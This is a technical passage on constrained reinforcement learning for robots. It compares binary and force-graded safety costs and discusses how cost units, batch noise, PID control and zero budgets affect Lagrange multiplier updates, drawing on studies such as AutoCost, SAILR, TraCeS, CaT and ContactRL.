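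Binary costs avoid this problem, but the effect of a given multiplier step size still depends on whether the software averages costs per episode or per step. Tomilin and colleagues compare the average cost per step with d/T, where T is the episode length, and use a multiplier step size of 3. For episodes of 1,000 steps, this is equivalent to a step size of 0.003 on episode totals.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, demonstrated the effect by rescaling the reward. When they multiplied it by 10, training behaved as if they had divided the multiplier's settings by 10. Their remedy multiplies the cost gradient by

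‖∇R(π)‖ / ‖∇C(π)‖

so that reward and cost pull equally hard on the policy when λ = 1. With this correction, learning curves were nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

The batch-by-batch rescaling mentioned earlier also makes the cost's influence on the policy independent of k, but only if the code normalises the cost advantage separately. Many implementations apply the rescaling to this quantity, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the predicted cost of an action minus the expected cost in that state. If the code instead normalises the combined value, reward minus λ times cost, the balance between reward and cost still depends on the cost's unit.

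Neither correction changes the multiplier's own update, which still adds up k(C − d). An adaptive optimiser such as Adam corrects for the factor k there by dividing each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size.

| Training set-up | Factor by which the penalty's response speeds up |
| --- | --- |
| Plain gradient steps | k² |
| Adam for the multiplier | k |
| Separately normalised cost advantages, or the gradient ratio | k |
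| Adam together with either of these | 1 |

Dividing cost and budget by the budget also removes the unit, unless the budget is zero. (Taking the square root of the force, or dividing by a moving maximum as the walking-robot method CaT does, tames large numbers too, but a square root also changes how hard contacts weigh against light ones.)

A common safeguard against large multipliers also depends on the cost's units. Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause huge policy updates. If the ideal λ is 1 per newton-step, the division halves the gradient. With force in kilonewtons, the ideal λ becomes 1,000 and the division shrinks the same gradient by a factor of 1,001. Using Adam to update the policy's weights would largely cancel this difference.

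### How precisely a batch measures the budget

The update needs the policy's true average cost but gets an estimate from n episodes. Suppose a share p of episodes violates the limit, and the cost of a violating episode has mean μ and standard deviation vμ. The other episodes cost 0. The average cost is then pμ, the mean of the squared cost is pμ²(1 + v²), and the variance is

pμ²(1 + v²) − p²μ²

Dividing by n, taking the square root and dividing by the average gives the relative error:

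√( (1 + v² − p) / (n p) )

An episode-level binary cost, which is 1 if the episode contains any violation, has v = 0. With p = 1% and n = 1,000:

| Cost of a violating episode | v | Relative error | Episodes needed to match the binary cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 0 | 31% | 1,000 |
| Exponentially distributed | 1 | 45% | about 2,000 |
| Heavier tail | 2 | 71% | about 5,000 |
| Heavier still | 3 | 100% | about 10,100 |

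If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, the formula gives no finite error. A graded cost therefore distinguishes between violations but gives a less precise estimate of how much of the budget the policy is using.

The advantage of a binary cost applies when the cost counts episodes. A cost that counts steps above the threshold also varies in size, because one episode may have one such step and another forty. If those counts vary as much as an exponential distribution, the error is again 45%. The noise matters mainly when violations are rare. If every episode violates the limit, exponentially distributed severity gives an error of only 3%.

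Batches are often far smaller than 1,000 episodes. For example, a batch of 20,000 steps holds 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each. At p = 1%, about 82% of these batches contain no violation under either cost, and the multiplier falls after each one.

### One spike

Suppose the budget is 0.5 and 1% of episodes violate the limit by 50 newton-steps on average, so the average hinge cost is also 0.5. Then the force in one episode of a 1,000-episode batch reaches 5,050 N for a single step, perhaps because the simulator resolved an overlap badly. The excess of 5,000 adds 5 to the batch average, and λ rises by about 5η. A round without violations can lower λ by at most η times the budget, or 0.5η, so it takes ten such rounds to undo the spike. Until then, the penalty on every contact, including the light ones, is too high.

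Under the episode-level binary cost, the same spike adds 0.001 to an average of 0.01, and a tenth of the multiplier's decrease in one clean round offsets it.

The strong response to a real 5,050 N blow should come from the gradient on that episode, which discourages the particular motion. The multiplier λ is poorly suited to this because raising it increases the weight of all contacts equally.

Clipping limits the spike's effect on the average cost. With a hinge that reaches its maximum of 1 at 100 N, the spike adds at most 0.001. Clipping also limits the noise. If a violating episode has a cost between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, the relative error in the earlier example cannot exceed 45%. However, blows of 100 N and 5,050 N then receive the same cost.

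Another option is to cap λ, but the cap also has units. A cap of 10 per kilonewton-step is the same as 0.01 per newton-step. If the ideal multiplier is above the cap, training may never bring the policy within budget.

Adam reduces the immediate jump, but its running estimate of the squared gradient decays slowly. With the usual settings, a very large spike can shrink later steps for hundreds of rounds.

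### PID control

Even without spikes, the plain update tends to overshoot. It keeps raising λ while the cost is above budget, so λ is at its highest just as the policy becomes safe. The policy then becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

They point out that engineers know this rule as integral control, and they add the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

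λ = max(0, K_P (C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev))

I is the running sum of C − d, held at or above zero, and C_prev is the previous round's cost. The proportional term depends on the current excess and disappears once the excess does. The derivative term acts when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within budget.

In one task with a four-legged robot, raising K_I alone eventually removed the oscillations but lowered the reward, and in a related task the multiplier swung between extremes. A proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 damped most of the oscillations and kept rewards high over a wide range of K_I.

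These gains have the same unit problem as the step size, and the new terms add noise directly to λ. The derivative term is the difference between two noisy averages, so its error is about 1.4 times that of either average. Because the term counts only increases, this noise does not cancel out. If a policy's true cost is constant, the noise raises λ on average by about 0.18 K_D times the true cost for the binary cost, which has a 31% error, and by about 0.25 K_D times the true cost for the exponential cost, which has a 45% error. Stooke and colleagues reduce the noise by smoothing the inputs to both new terms.

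*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The plain and PID rules are special cases of this controller. All of the paper's tests were in simulation.

### A budget of zero

With d = 0, the update is λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + ηC(πₖ). Binary and graded costs are both non-negative, so the multiplier can never fall. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) makes this point and links the zero-violation setting to unstable training. As λ grows, it scales the cost gradient by a larger factor.

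If λ starts at 0, it always equals η times the sum of all batch averages so far, so early crashes raise it permanently. Under the hinge cost, the 5,050 N spike raises λ as much as ten ordinary rounds do, while under the binary cost it raises λ only as much as a tenth of a round.

No policy is strictly safe (below budget) when the budget is zero, which removes the usual limit on how large the multiplier must be. Let π* be the best policy within budget, λ* the ideal multiplier, and π̄ a policy whose cost is below the budget by a margin ξ. If the Lagrangian problem has the same solution as the original, no policy can score higher than R(π*) at λ*. In particular,

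R(π*) ≥ R(π̄) + λ*ξ, so λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π̄)) / ξ

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives a bound of this form. If the best reward is 10 and a motionless arm earns 0 reward with no safety cost, the margin equals the budget d and the bound is 10/d. The bound is 100 for a budget of 0.1, 10,000 for a budget of 0.001, and undefined for a budget of zero.

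*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) assumes that a strictly safe policy exists when it proves that the primal and dual problems have the same optimal value. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) makes the same assumption throughout. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) uses a constructed example to prove that no method for learning policies from recorded data can ensure zero violation if no strictly safe policy exists.

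A finite ideal multiplier can exist even without the guarantee. With finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem is a linear program, so one exists whenever some policy meets the budget. But if a robot's actions include Gaussian noise, there may be no such policy. In the earlier example with normally distributed forces, even a mean of 20 N left a 1 in 740 chance of exceeding 50 N. The expected cost is then always positive, and λ grows without limit.

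In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated game character an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with a feasible one. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed, even though the cost was binary and so at most 1 per step. They fixed the problem by making the weights on reward and constraints add up to 1, which keeps updates bounded, although an impossible constraint can still push the reward's weight close to zero.

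A small positive budget lets the multiplier fall again, but only by ηd per round at most.

### What sensitivity studies varied

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, especially when a network predicted a separate multiplier for each state. In the largest recent study, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues trained 2,480 policies on eight simulated tasks. They either fixed the multiplier at one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10 or adjusted it during training, using the plain update or a PID controller without its derivative term.

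No update rule was consistently best. In a task where a robot circles a point, with a budget of 25, the controller earned more reward than the plain update, and both stayed within budget. In a task where it drives to goals, with a budget of 10, the plain update averaged a cost of 9.1 and the controller averaged 27.5. Results also varied widely between training runs. In a button-pressing task with a budget of 25, the controller's average cost was 24.9, but the standard deviation across runs was 8.4, so an individual policy could exceed the budget even though the average did not.

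This was a limited test of PID control because Spoor and colleagues used only one proportional gain, 0.0001, which is thousands of times smaller than the 0.25 and 1 that worked for Stooke and colleagues. They also applied the gradient-ratio correction in every run, which hides part of the unit problem. They varied the budget and the update rule but not the form of the cost.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine a kind of all-or-nothing switching that has nothing to do with binary costs. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ. The exact minimiser is therefore 0 when the average cost is below budget and the largest allowed value when it is above. Their method replaces the jump with a continuous response. Between its lower and upper limits,

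λ = β (c + m − d)

where c is the average cost, β is a constant, and m is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with high reward after the penalty. If every episode costs 15 and the budget is 25, then c + m − d is 5, and with β = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.5. The penalty thus starts before the policy exceeds its budget.

Compared with the plain update, the share of training updates with cost above budget fell from 38.7% to 6.7% on one walking task and from 41.7% to 13.0% on the other. The multiplier moved at least ten times as much per update, so a steady cost does not require a steady multiplier.

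The method has no multiplier step size, but the units of the cost still matter. Multiplying the cost by k divides the ideal λ by k and multiplies c + m − d by k, so β must be divided by k². The multiplier also responds more gently when costs vary more between episodes, which might help with noisy graded costs, though Yu and colleagues did not test this.

Tomilin and colleagues come closest to comparing forms of cost, because they swept the multiplier's step size on tasks with different kinds of cost. In Point Goal, the cost increases as a robot goes deeper into a hazard zone. In Reacher, an arm incurs a fixed cost per step for each hazard it overlaps. Both tasks have a cost budget of 25.

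| Multiplier step size | Point Goal (graded): cost | Point Goal: reward | Reacher (binary): cost | Reacher: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 24.0 | 56.8 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 50.7 |
| 30 | 25.0 | 34.1 | 28.3 | 40.6 |

The binary task was much more sensitive, but the sweep cannot show whether the form of the cost was responsible, because the robots, tasks and episode lengths also differ and each figure averages only three training runs. The speed-limit task, which has binary and hinge versions, would allow a cleaner test, but the sweep did not include it.

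## What have experiments with sparse and graded costs found?

Robots have usually learned safer behaviour from costs that change gradually than from binary costs. In most of these experiments, though, the gradual cost served as a warning before a violation and did not measure its severity. None of the six relevant studies from 2021 to 2026 compares a binary cost with a force-graded cost while keeping everything else the same. Such a test would train one robot arm twice on the same task, first with a cost of 1 for each step above 50 N and then with a cost equal to the excess force. The two cost budgets would have to be equally hard to meet, and the test would compare how often and how hard the arm hits things after each training run.

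### Robots that miss a budget of zero

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023), one of the older studies, started from a failure of two standard algorithms in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot drives to goals or pushes a box while avoiding obstacles. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead restricts each update to policies whose estimated cost is within budget. When the budget was 0.5, the average cost settled at 0.5, but when it was zero, both algorithms kept violating the constraint even after training had converged.

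Setting the budget below zero reduced violations only for CPO. At −0.1 they almost disappeared, and at −1 they stopped, but CPO's reward dropped sharply. No policy can meet a negative budget if costs are never negative, so CPO stopped optimizing for the task and only reduced cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a budget of zero.

He and colleagues attribute the failure to the cost function. They describe the usual cost as an indicator, positive in unsafe states and zero elsewhere, and compare it to a sparse reward. Their appendix defines part of the benchmark differently. Hitting a pillar does have a cost of 1, but entering a hazard zone has a cost of

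max(0, R − D)

where R is the radius of the zone and D is the robot's distance from its centre. This is penetration depth in the sense of distance inside a marked zone, so it is a graded cost. Both algorithms missed zero on the hazard tasks as well as the pillar tasks.

The all-or-nothing form therefore can't be the whole explanation. Both costs are zero until the robot is in the wrong place, so both are sparse when violations are rare. A budget of zero also causes problems, because the multiplier can never fall and a policy with random actions may always have some chance of a violation.

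### Charging the robot for getting closer

To give the robot an earlier signal, He and colleagues tried three costs that depend on the distance D to the nearest obstacle. The table shows these costs for a robot that starts 1 m from a hazard, approaches to 0.4 m in 30 steps of 2 cm, waits for 10 steps, and then backs away in another 30 steps.

| Cost | Formula for cₜ | Total (D in metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
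| Graded approach | max(0, Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) | 0.6 |
| Binary approach | 1 if Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ ≥ 0, else 0 | 40 |
| Signed change | Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ | 0 |

With the graded approach cost, CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned much less reward. PPO-Lagrangian ended with close to zero violations and a satisfactory reward. With the binary approach cost, violations were about the same, but both algorithms' rewards collapsed.

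This pair of results is the closest to a matched comparison in the six studies. Both use the same robot, algorithms and zero budget, and both costs respond to approaching an obstacle. PPO-Lagrangian did clearly better with the graded cost. However, the costs measure distance rather than force, and they differ in more than their form.

As printed, the binary formula assigns a cost even when the robot stands still, because a change of zero counts as an approach. It also gives a slow approach a higher total cost than a fast one. Covering the 60 cm in steps of 1 cm takes 60 steps and gives a binary cost of 60 instead of 30, whereas the graded cost is 0.6 at either speed.

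The costs also differ in size. A 2 cm step has a cost of 0.02 under the graded formula and 1 under the binary one, 50 times as much. With the plain multiplier update, the penalty grows with the square of the cost's scale. If He and colleagues used the same multiplier settings for both, the penalty for approaching was about 2,500 times as large under the binary cost, which alone could explain the lost reward.

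Neither algorithm reached zero violations with the signed cost. He et al. point out that its negative values make a zero budget meaningless. In the example, the retreat cancels the approach, so the total depends only on the first and last distances. A robot could drive through a hazard with a total cost of zero if it ended as far away as it had started.

### A searched cost that acts as a safety margin

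Since none of the hand-made costs gave both zero violations and good reward, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. The candidates were neural networks with 41 parameters that turned the robot's obstacle readings into an extra cost. The search started with 50 random candidates and trained both algorithms with each. It kept the 10% with the fewest violations, randomly changed them to produce the next generation, and repeated the process. When more than 10% of the candidates had no violations, it chose among them by reward. The search took about 54 hours.

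Adding the winning cost to the original one brought both PPO-Lagrangian and CPO to zero violations on four tasks with a simple robot, though both earned less reward. The search had not used three of these tasks. The added cost also worked for both algorithms on a wheeled car. On a four-legged robot, it worked only with PPO-Lagrangian, because CPO never learned the task with or without it.

A map of the winning extra cost shows that it penalizes the robot for being right next to a hazard, so it works as a safety margin. True violations fell to the budget of zero, but the sum of the original and extra costs never did, because the robot still sometimes entered the margin without entering the hazard.

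A handmade margin three times the standard width also eliminated violations, but with much less reward. This suggests that a warning zone is enough to reach zero violations and that the search mainly found one that sacrificed less reward. When He and colleagues removed the original cost and kept only the searched cost, violations were well below those of the ordinary algorithms but did not reach zero.

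### Warnings that allow for a wrong prediction

A margin can also protect against errors in a robot's predictions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) tested this with a simulated robot that earns reward for moving quickly around a circle but must stay in a strip narrower than the circle. The paper's algorithm, SAILR, predicts the future cost of each action the policy proposes. If the action is predicted to be more dangerous than braking, a backup policy brakes instead and the learning policy receives a penalty.

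The binary cost is 1 outside the strip and 0 inside. The alternative, which they call a shaped cost, is

max(0, 1 − D/0.5)

where D is the distance to the edge of the strip, counted as zero outside it. The cost starts to rise half a unit before the edge, reaches 1 at the edge and stays there. A robot just over the line therefore has the same cost as one far beyond it, so this cost is graded by closeness and says nothing about severity.

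Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with three ways of predicting the cost: an exact model of the robot, a model with half the robot's true mass, and a neural network. With the shaped cost, all three versions beat CPO and two multiplier-based methods on reward and on safety both during and after training. With the binary cost, only the version with the exact model earned high reward and stayed safe during training.

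The shaped cost helps when the model has the wrong mass. A model that assumes half the robot's true mass predicts that it will brake twice as hard, so it underestimates stopping distances. Suppose the robot is 0.3 units from the edge and moving towards it at a speed of 1. With the paper's settings, it needs about 0.5 units to stop, but the model predicts 0.25. The predicted stopping point is 0.05 units inside the strip, so its binary cost is 0, but the real robot overshoots the edge by about 0.2 units. The shaped cost of the same point is 0.9. At this speed, the shaped cost of the predicted stopping point first rises above zero when the robot is 0.75 units from the edge, which leaves enough room for the real robot to brake.

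In the experiment with the wrong mass, violations kept accumulating under the binary cost, and the policy's reward and safety both deteriorated. The shaped cost led to far fewer violations and steady training.

This older ablation covers one simple task, with ten training runs per method, and its cost guides a safeguard instead of a Lagrange multiplier. It also doesn't test a binary cost whose boundary lies half a unit further in. Such a cost would also give an early warning, so the ablation can't show whether the gradual rise matters or only the early warning does.

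### Spreading one label over many steps

Engineers don't always have a sensor that can supply a graded cost. Two methods from 2026 use yes-or-no judgements of whole episodes, or parts of them, to calculate a cost for every step.

RCI, the method from *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spreads an expert's mark over the steps of a recorded episode. Each unsafe recording stops at the first violation. A neural network reads an episode step by step and predicts after each step what the final mark will be. A step's cost is how much it raises this prediction.

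Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and the episode ends in a violation. The step costs are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 0.9. The method adds the missing 0.1 to the last step so the total equals the expert's mark of 1.

This correction keeps every episode's total cost the same, however poor the predictions are. Every policy therefore has the same expected total cost, and the same policies stay within budget. The Lagrangian also keeps its value for any multiplier λ, so the ideal policy and multiplier do not change.

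The proof uses undiscounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving half of a cost of 1 from step 100 to step 50 raises the discounted total by about a third, from 0.37 to 0.49, which makes the same budget harder to meet.

A cost critic normally learns to predict the cost of the current step plus its own prediction for the next step. If the only cost comes at the end of a 100-step episode, information about it has to pass back through up to 100 predictions, each with its own error. Redistribution with RCI helps by placing a cost at the step where the situation became dangerous. On a simulated highway, a critic trained on the original marks predicted almost no cost until the moment of violation, even when the car was already dangerously close to another vehicle. A critic trained on the redistributed costs predicted a steadily increasing cost as the car approached traffic.

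The paper reports roughly five times fewer violations on the highway task and on one where a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard zone. On the highway, RCI's reward was not statistically significantly different from that of a policy that ignored safety. RCI was also more robust than the other methods when the researchers shifted the stopping points by up to 15 steps or reversed a fifth of the marks.

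For each method, the researchers tried several budgets, trained three policies at each and reported results for the policy with the fewest violations, so the methods were not compared at a matched budget. Both hazards depend on distance, so the arm's result is about entering a forbidden region, not about contact force.

### Learning what a reviewer would reject

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the robot neither the cost nor its limit. A reviewer only says whether the robot's behaviour up to a given point is still acceptable. A neural network learns to predict the probability that a reviewer would accept the behaviour, and each step multiplies this probability by a factor between 0 and 1. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor.

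If a step cuts the predicted probability of acceptance from 0.98 to 0.49, for example, its factor is 0.5 and its cost is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A step that hardly changes the probability has a cost near zero. The logarithm turns the product of these factors into a sum of costs, which an ordinary constrained learning algorithm can use. The designer chooses the share of episodes that should be acceptable. The main experiments use 90%, which gives a budget of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A policy that meets this budget has an average predicted probability of acceptance of at least 90%.

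The tests covered 12 simulated tasks with a binary true cost, where an episode was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. The TraCeS policies had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost and the limit, exceeded 25 on five tasks and earned more reward than TraCeS on 11.

PPO-Lagrangian and TraCeS had different goals, so comparing their results does not show that the learned cost is a better training signal than the true binary one. PPO-Lagrangian had to keep the average cost at 25, which allows many episodes to exceed that limit, while TraCeS aimed to keep 90% of episodes within it. One would expect a stricter goal to lower both cost and reward. On five tasks, PPO-Lagrangian also had both a lower cost and a higher reward than TraCeS. On HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot has to run without going too fast, PPO-Lagrangian had an average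 cost of 2.1, compared with 22.4 for TraCeS, and earned about a quarter more reward.

On the longer tasks, TraCeS received a judgement every 20 steps, so an episode of 1,000 steps could provide 50. Low and colleagues also trained the network on existing recordings beforehand. The results still show that a robot can learn to stay within a limit that nobody has written down as a formula.

The approach could in principle capture severity without a force sensor. If a reviewer accepted episodes with scrapes but rejected those with crashes, the network could learn to assign crashes a higher cost, as long as the robot's observations differed between the two. The benchmark tasks did not test this, because the true cost in each was binary.

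### Penalties that grow with the size of a violation

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, grade the violation itself, whereas the studies so far mostly grade what happens before one. They trained the four-legged robot Solo-12 to walk without exceeding limits on joint torque, foot contact force and several other quantities. Each violation takes away part of the reward that the robot could still earn in the episode, and the method has no budget or Lagrange multiplier.

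The part it loses is

δ = p × min(1, v / v_max)

where v is the amount by which the robot exceeds a limit. The scale v_max is a moving average of the largest violation in each batch, and p is the largest share that a violation of this limit can take. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ applies. The algorithm then multiplies the reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ.

For foot contact, the limit is 50 N and p is 1. Suppose v_max is 70 N. A footfall of 60 N exceeds the limit by 10 N, so the robot loses 14% of its remaining reward. A footfall of 120 N exceeds it by 70 N, so the robot loses all of its remaining reward. Under binary termination, the robot would lose all of it in both cases, so it would gain nothing by reducing the force from 120 N to 60 N.

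The moving scale makes the penalty stricter as the robot improves. Once v_max has fallen to 20 N, the same 60 N footfall takes away half of the remaining reward. One extreme force reading makes the penalty on later contacts lighter, whereas with a Lagrange multiplier it makes the penalty on every later contact heavier. If the newest batch has a weight of 5% in the moving average, an excess of 5,000 N raises v_max from 70 N to about 317 N, and the loss for a 60 N footfall drops from 14% to 3%.

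Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each:

| Method | Reward | Time above the torque limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary termination | 0 | not reported |
| Graded termination, p = 1 for every limit | 0 | not reported |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

Binary termination probably failed because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of the more than 60 limits, so it loses all its reward at every step and has nothing to learn from. A binary cost plateaus in a similar way when every action the policy tries has a cost of 1.

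Grading alone did not solve the problem, as the second row shows. In the successful version, p was 1 only for foot forces and for collisions of the knees and body. For all other limits, it started at 0.05 and rose to 0.25 during training, which let the robot explore before the limits were enforced more strictly. Chane-Sane and colleagues did not test binary termination with the same low values of p, so it is unknown how much of the gain from 0 to 683 came from grading the violations and how much came from punishing them lightly at first.

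The comparison with N-P3O doesn't separate the two forms of cost either, because Chane-Sane and colleagues gave N-P3O graded costs as well. The difference between 8% and 0.5% is therefore a difference between algorithms. N-P3O adds penalties for violations to PPO's objective, and they had to turn two of its constraints, on the timing and number of foot contacts, into rewards because it struggled to learn otherwise.

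The table also reports how often the torque was too high, but not by how much, and joint torque is a different quantity from contact force. Still, the method worked on a real robot, which succeeded in 79% of attempts on stairs, a slope and a platform, and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time.

### A force term that rewards gentle contact

Only one of the six studies compares a graded force signal with constrained learning algorithms on a task where a robot arm has to touch something. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to pick small objects out of a person's palm, with a limit of 50 N on the force against the hand. Their method includes force in the reward and has no separate cost or budget.

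The paper writes the force term as two formulas, one for contact below the limit and one for contact above it. Both simplify to

50 − F

where F is the contact force in newtons. Without contact, the term is 0. A touch at 10 N therefore earns 40 and a blow at 60 N loses 10. Unlike a hinge cost, this term has no kink at the threshold. The arm gains as much by reducing a touch from 20 N to 10 N as by reducing a blow from 60 N to 50 N.

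An arm rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 N in 52% of 1,000 simulated episodes. Adding the force term reduced this to 13%, without lowering the reward or lengthening the task. This is the clearest measurement of what a force signal adds, but it compares the force signal only with having no safety signal. Mulkana and colleagues did not test a fixed penalty for every contact above 50 N, which would have shown whether the size of the force mattered.

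Doubling the weight of the force term made the arm too cautious. The final version kept the doubled weight but added terms for smooth motion and for slowing down near the hand. It exceeded the limit in 0.2% of episodes, with a median peak force below 10 N.

A force penalty can discourage a robot from exploring contact at all, because touching nothing is the surest way to avoid the penalty. This reward counters that by giving a bonus of 500 for reaching the object and by scoring gentle contact higher than no contact. Even with the doubled weight, the bonus and the force term together stay positive up to 300 N. A cost in a constrained problem cannot reward gentle contact in this way, because its best possible value is zero, and an arm that never moves achieves that.

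Mulkana and colleagues then compared the final version with CPO and with SAC-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a learned critic:

| Method | Successful pickups | Mean force ± standard deviation | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ContactRL | 87% | 9.9 ± 14.7 N | 1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 56% | 14.8 ± 29.6 N | 1 |
| CPO | 33% | 6.1 ± 44.0 N | 7 |

ContactRL was much better at the task but had no fewer violations than SAC-Lagrangian. The paper gives the rate for a single violation as 0.2%, although one in 1,000 episodes would be 0.1%. CPO had the lowest mean force but the most violations. The large standard deviation of its force suggests a few hard impacts among many light touches or misses.

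The paper does not state which cost or budget the two constrained algorithms received. If the cost was 1 for any force above 50 N, the results would give some evidence about how binary and graded signals compare. If the cost was the force itself, the results would mainly compare a fixed reward term with constrained optimisation. A very strict budget could also explain the low success rates, whatever the form of the cost.

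Mulkana and colleagues also tested the arm on 12 people in 360 handovers, and the contact force stayed below 10 N. A separate safeguard capped the kinetic energy of the arm's moving end at 0.3 joules (about 0.8 m/s) throughout the trials, so they can't show how gentle the learned policy would have been by itself.

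## What does a safety budget promise under each kind of cost?

A safety budget limits average cost, but most people would rather know how many episodes will contain a collision or how hard the worst collision will be. A binary budget can limit the number of episodes with a collision, and a graded budget can limit the force of the impacts, but both limits are usually loose.

### A budget between 0 and 1

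Roy and colleagues, who train simulated video-game characters, argue for binary costs because the designer can then choose the budget without a trial run. To show the trouble with fixed penalties, they trained a character to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping up its energy 99% of the time. They subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each rule broken in a step, and tried seven penalty sizes per rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

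With only the marker rule, all seven runs obeyed it and several also did the task well. With the marker and lava rules, 2 of 49 runs obeyed the rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of 343 did. The penalties in this search were all-or-nothing, so the result is evidence against fixed weights but not evidence for or against graded costs.

A constrained method finds the weights by itself, but the designer still has to choose the budget. Roy and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers first trained an unconstrained policy, just to see what range of costs was typical. A binary cost makes this step unnecessary. The average of a number that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

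C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] = Σₜ γᵗ P(event at step t)

Dividing by Z = Σₜ γᵗ turns the sum into a weighted average of probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. The constraint C(π) ≤ d becomes

C(π) / Z ≤ d / Z

and d/Z is the highest acceptable rate of the event. Without discounting, Z is the number of steps, so a rate of 1% in a 1,000-step episode corresponds to a budget of 10. In practice Roy and colleagues give every step in a batch equal weight, which makes the rate a plain share of steps. They set it to 0.01 for standing in lava, 0.10 for looking away from the marker and 0.40 for being off the ground.

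Binary costs are also easy to reverse. The designer can require a behaviour instead of forbidding it by replacing cₜ with 1 − cₜ. Flipping the sign of an arbitrary cost is riskier because it turns a penalty into a bonus, and a policy may then prolong the episode to collect more of it.

The problem was not easy even with readable budgets. The character met each of five constraints when the researchers applied them one at a time. With all five together, it met the constraints but failed the task until the researchers added another constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes.

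### Rates for events, averages for quantities

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) use both kinds of cost in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*. They trained walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot under 11 constraints, six binary and five on averages. The table gives examples, with the limits for Raibo, their main four-legged robot.

| Constraint | Cost at each step | Limit on the average |
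| --- | --- | --- |
| Body contact | 1 if the robot hits itself or touches the ground with anything but its feet | 0.025 |
| Joint torque | Share of joints outside the motors' range | 0.025 |
| Gait | Share of legs out of time with the planned gait | 0.25 |
| Foot slip | Mean sliding speed of the points in contact | 0.2 m/s |
| Foot clearance | Minus the mean height of the feet at the top of their swing | −0.07 m |

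They use a binary cost for anything the robot should avoid at every step. Ideally the limit would be zero, but a policy with random actions can hardly meet that, so they choose a small number. An average suits foot slip better, because a foot always slides a little on slippery ground and a rule against any sliding would be impossible to obey. The average also has a unit that an engineer can interpret. For example, to make the robot lift its feet at least 10 cm, the engineer sets the clearance limit to −0.1 m.

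An engineer can't tell from a familiar unit which value the robot can achieve, though. Kim and colleagues set two of their average limits, on foot slip and unwanted body motion, after looking at training logs, which is much like the trial run that a binary cost is supposed to make unnecessary.

A small limit can also be more lenient than it looks. The robots have 12 joints, so a limit of 0.025 on the share of joints outside their torque range lets one joint leave its range in 30% of all steps. The trained policies stayed well below the limit. The real Raibo had a torque cost of 0.002 over about 25 minutes of outdoor walking.

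The training algorithm works with discounted totals, so Kim and colleagues convert each per-step limit D into a budget:

d = D / (1 − γ)

The divisor 1 − γ comes from the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). A rate of 1% at a discount factor of 0.99 gives a budget of 0.01/0.01 = 1. Without discounting, the same rate over 1,000 steps gives a budget of 10, so a designer who copies a budget between these two setups can accidentally change the permitted rate tenfold.

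The conversion is exact only if violations are equally likely at every step. Suppose a policy obeys the limit for the first 458 steps of a 1,000-step episode and breaks it at all 542 remaining steps. Its discounted total is just under 1, so it meets a budget meant to allow a 1% violation rate while breaking the limit 54% of the time. Roy and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting every step equally.

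### How many episodes, and how many crashes?

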